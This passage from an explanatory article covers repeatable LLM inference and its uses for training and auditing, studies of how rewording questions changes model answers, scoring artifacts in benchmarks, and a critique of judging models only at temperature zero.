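Repeatability also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies usually run the model in one program to write the answers and in another to train it. Because the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the model learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the scores collapse partway through training. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. Zhang and colleagues report that exact agreement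 also led to faster training and better models.

A third use is auditing. A customer has little way of knowing whether the provider is running a cheaper, compressed version of a model or has made a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The fault sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

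Their audit works even when the model draws tokens at random. Many programs make the draw by adding a random number to each score and taking the largest total:

$$\text{next token} = \text{the } i \text{ that maximises } \; \ell_i + T g_i.$$

If the numbers g_i come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token wins with exactly the probability p_i given by the temperature formula. The random seed determines the g_i, so an auditor who knows the seed can work out which token should have won at each step. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched the expected ones. From 300 tokens, they could distinguish the full model from a heavily compressed one almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

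None of these uses depends on the answer being right, and a wrong birthplace would come out wrong all 1,000 times.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question changes the input, so even a deterministic model can answer the new version differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with each model always choosing the most probable next token. A language model rewrote each question several times, and two automatic checks removed versions whose meaning had changed. The table gives some of their results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The last column is the share of problems that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others.

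| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Problems with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% |

Average accuracy changes only modestly because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The clearest case is a small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, but for 23% of the questions, its answer changed category (correct, incorrect or not attempted) between the two methods.

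Some of the rewritten questions may have been faulty. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that the two wordings meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining few per cent could explain part of the drop of about five points in all the strong models' scores on GSM8K, but Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after a stricter check. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

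In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. Its score fell to 38.2% if a problem counted only when the model solved every version, and rose to 99.2% if solving any one version was enough.

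A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 wordings of a problem would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. Judging a model by its worst result therefore understates its typical accuracy, just as the top score among many guessers is higher than their typical score.

The rewordings themselves may also be flawed. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under the most harmful kind, which turns a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example about the thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The shortened version printed in the paper contains none of the measurements, so a reader can't tell whether the model had received them. Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the rewordings and mark the answers, and acknowledge that no person verified either step. When different models did these jobs, the average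 share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 46% to about 35%. The team also ran each wording only once, in vLLM at temperature zero, so batch effects may have caused some of the changes.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. This is true in percentage points, because a model that solves 93% of the problems can lose more points than one that solves 48%. But Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers under the strict standard, while Mistral-7B, the weakest model overall, lost 94%. By this measure, the stronger model is less fragile, which agrees with the finding that larger models are more consistent.

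### When the scoring is at fault

A model can also seem sensitive to wording because the test is marked badly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and traced much of the variation to two scoring methods. Rigid matching accepts only an answer in an expected form, so it can reject a correct synonym. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option, rather than having the model write an answer, so an option can get a low probability because its phrasing is unusual.

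*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses the second problem by scoring several paraphrases of every option and keeping each option's best score. This reduced gaps in the results. Paraphrasing only the correct option would inflate a model's score, so all the options need paraphrases.

This criticism applies less to the two paraphrase studies, because both had the models write out their answers and accepted equivalent forms, such as "twelve" for 12 or 0.25 for 1/4. Older reports seem to have exaggerated the problem, but a real sensitivity probably remains.

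Some tests of newer models found that rewording prompts made little overall difference. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories of a user, reworded 50 cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one kind of case went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, an increase of four cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models across 262 reworded prompts. But overall rates can stay steady while individual answers change in both directions, as happened with the small Qwen model.

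### Does one fixed answer hide the risk?

Joshi and colleagues argue that making language models deterministic is a mistake. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and an evaluator who sees only one of them learns little about the rest. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability q each time the program draws one at random. The probability of at least one harmful answer in k independent draws is

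$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is about 15%. If the top answer at temperature zero is harmless, an evaluator who tests only that answer will record no risk, however many times they run the test.

A single answer can also understate a model's ability. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of random draws but a wrong one at temperature zero. A majority vote over nine draws would then be right 73% of the time.

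The arithmetic is sound, and it matters whenever a company tests a model at temperature zero and then sells it at a higher temperature. The paper's experiments are weaker evidence, because one table's caption describes its values as "simulated", another table's caption refers to "our simulations", and one figure's caption labels it a placeholder.

The argument is about temperature zero, not repeatable software. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two at first, but in their comparisons they use "deterministic" to mean temperature zero. An evaluator can run the model at a normal temperature with 1,000 recorded seeds on batch-invariant software and get up to 1,000 different answers, which anyone with the same setup can reproduce. If 1% of answers are harmful, about ten of these will be, and an engineer can rerun those ten to investigate. Even 299 draws would give a 95% chance of seeing at least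 one harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested their method this way, with random draws and fixed seeds.

Recorded seeds don't guarantee the same text, because they fix the random numbers g_i but the scores ℓ_i can still change with the batch. The 98% match in the audits applies to tokens that the auditor checked one by one against the recorded text. If the auditor had to regenerate the text from the start, and each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full only 13% of the time.

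The accidental variation at temperature zero is also not a good substitute for random draws. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace probably had nearly equal probabilities, yet one appeared 992 times and the other eight. Those counts reflect the load on the server more than the model's uncertainty.

Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is useful for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and some kinds of training, but they object to making it the normal way to run and judge a model. Recording seeds largely resolves the objection for judging. The objection is stronger for everyday use, because a person who asks a repeatable chatbot the same question twice gets the same answer and may take the agreement as confirmation. Asking again in different words is a better check. Evaluators also need to vary the wording as well as the seed, since 1,000 draws from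 one prompt measure the risk only for that prompt.
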